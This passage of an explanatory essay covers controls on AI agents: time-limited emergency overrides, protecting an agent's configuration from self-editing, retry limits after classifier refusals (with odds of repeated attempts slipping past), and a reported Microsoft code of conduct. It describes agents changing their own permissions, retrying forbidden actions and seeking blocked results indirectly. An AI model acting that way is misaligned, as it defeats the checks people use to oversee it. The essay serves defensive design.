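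Policy judgements are harder still, because often no test can settle them. Publishing software could block the infusion-pump rule until someone had entered how many set-ups temporary nurses perform, but it couldn't determine whether the figure justified the rule. Some engineering controls also work for policy. The regulator could try the pump rule in a few hospitals first, and have it expire after six months unless the director renews it. The expiry date would work like a slow rollback, ending the rule even if nobody admits it was a mistake.

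### Emergency overrides

Designers should decide in advance who can override a rule that will sometimes be wrong at a bad moment. If demand really did double one night, the engineer on call at the booking company could lift the one-at-a-time cap on new servers for an hour, with a maximum of eight servers. The system would immediately notify a second engineer, record the reason and remove the extra servers when the hour ended unless somebody renewed them. The agent could recommend an override but not trigger one.

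The override keeps a maximum and a time limit because the agent's explanation could still mislead the engineer. It shouldn't cover irreversible actions such as deleting a table, which will rarely end an outage. If the disk is full, the company can usually buy more space instead.

When Codex's AI reviewer refuses an action, the user can select the recent refusal and approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. This is a good model for routine work, but a company dealing with an emergency would want an override that a second refusal couldn't block.

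Overrides can become the normal way to work. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) found that staff at hospitals in Norway had overridden the usual limits on access for 54 per cent of patients' records. Much of this access was probably legitimate, since doctors do see patients whom the system hasn't assigned to them, but a suspicious override is hard to spot among thousands of ordinary ones. If staff override a rule every week, its owners should either change the rule or find out why people keep needing the exception.

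### Who may change the limits

An agent that can edit its own limits isn't really subject to them, so Codex protects the folder that holds its configuration, and Anthropic's classifier is meant to block an agent's attempts to change its own permissions. Claude Code also doesn't let files in a shared project add rules for the classifier, because anyone who could edit the project could then add their own permissions.

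An agent can still recommend that a person change the limit. It might propose cutting the 30-day lock to three days because none of the last 40 deletions caused a problem. That could be a bad proposal even if the statistic is true. With 40 harmless deletions, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as about 7 per cent, and the lock is worth having even if only a third of 1 per cent of deletions are mistakes. A shorter lock would also apply to every table from then on, whereas an override puts only one table at risk.

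A person therefore has to approve any change to a control, and this approval needs more care than most. The approver should come from outside the team that wants the change, and should decide during working hours rather than during an outage. The company can also test the new rule against past mistakes to see which ones it would have let through. A good argument could still persuade the approver despite these precautions, but a person has to set the limits, because a machine that set them would itself need limits set by a person.

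### What an agent does after a refusal

A control is also less safe if the agent keeps trying after a refusal. If an agent made three attempts at the same forbidden result, and each had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past Anthropic's classifier, at least one would succeed 43 per cent of the time. The real figure may be lower, since a classifier that blocks the first attempt will probably block a similar one. To limit repeated attempts, Anthropic stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops it after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, and instructs it not to seek the same result by indirect means.

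On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that sets behavioural boundaries for its in-house models, according to Gibson (2026) in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule, and human control ranks above finishing the job, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the 37-page document in training. It is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

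The code would govern how a model behaves, so it isn't a machine-enforced control. There is no evidence yet of how reliably training will produce the behaviour. The code would be most useful where fixed rules are weakest, in cases their writers didn't foresee. Under the code, an agent that couldn't delete the old rates table would report that the lock had 12 days left and wouldn't look for another way to free the space.

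Such an agent will also fail at tasks it should have finished, because some rules are badly written. That will frustrate the engineer who has to step in. But each failure comes with the name of the rule that caused it, so the engineer can ask whoever has authority over that rule to change it.
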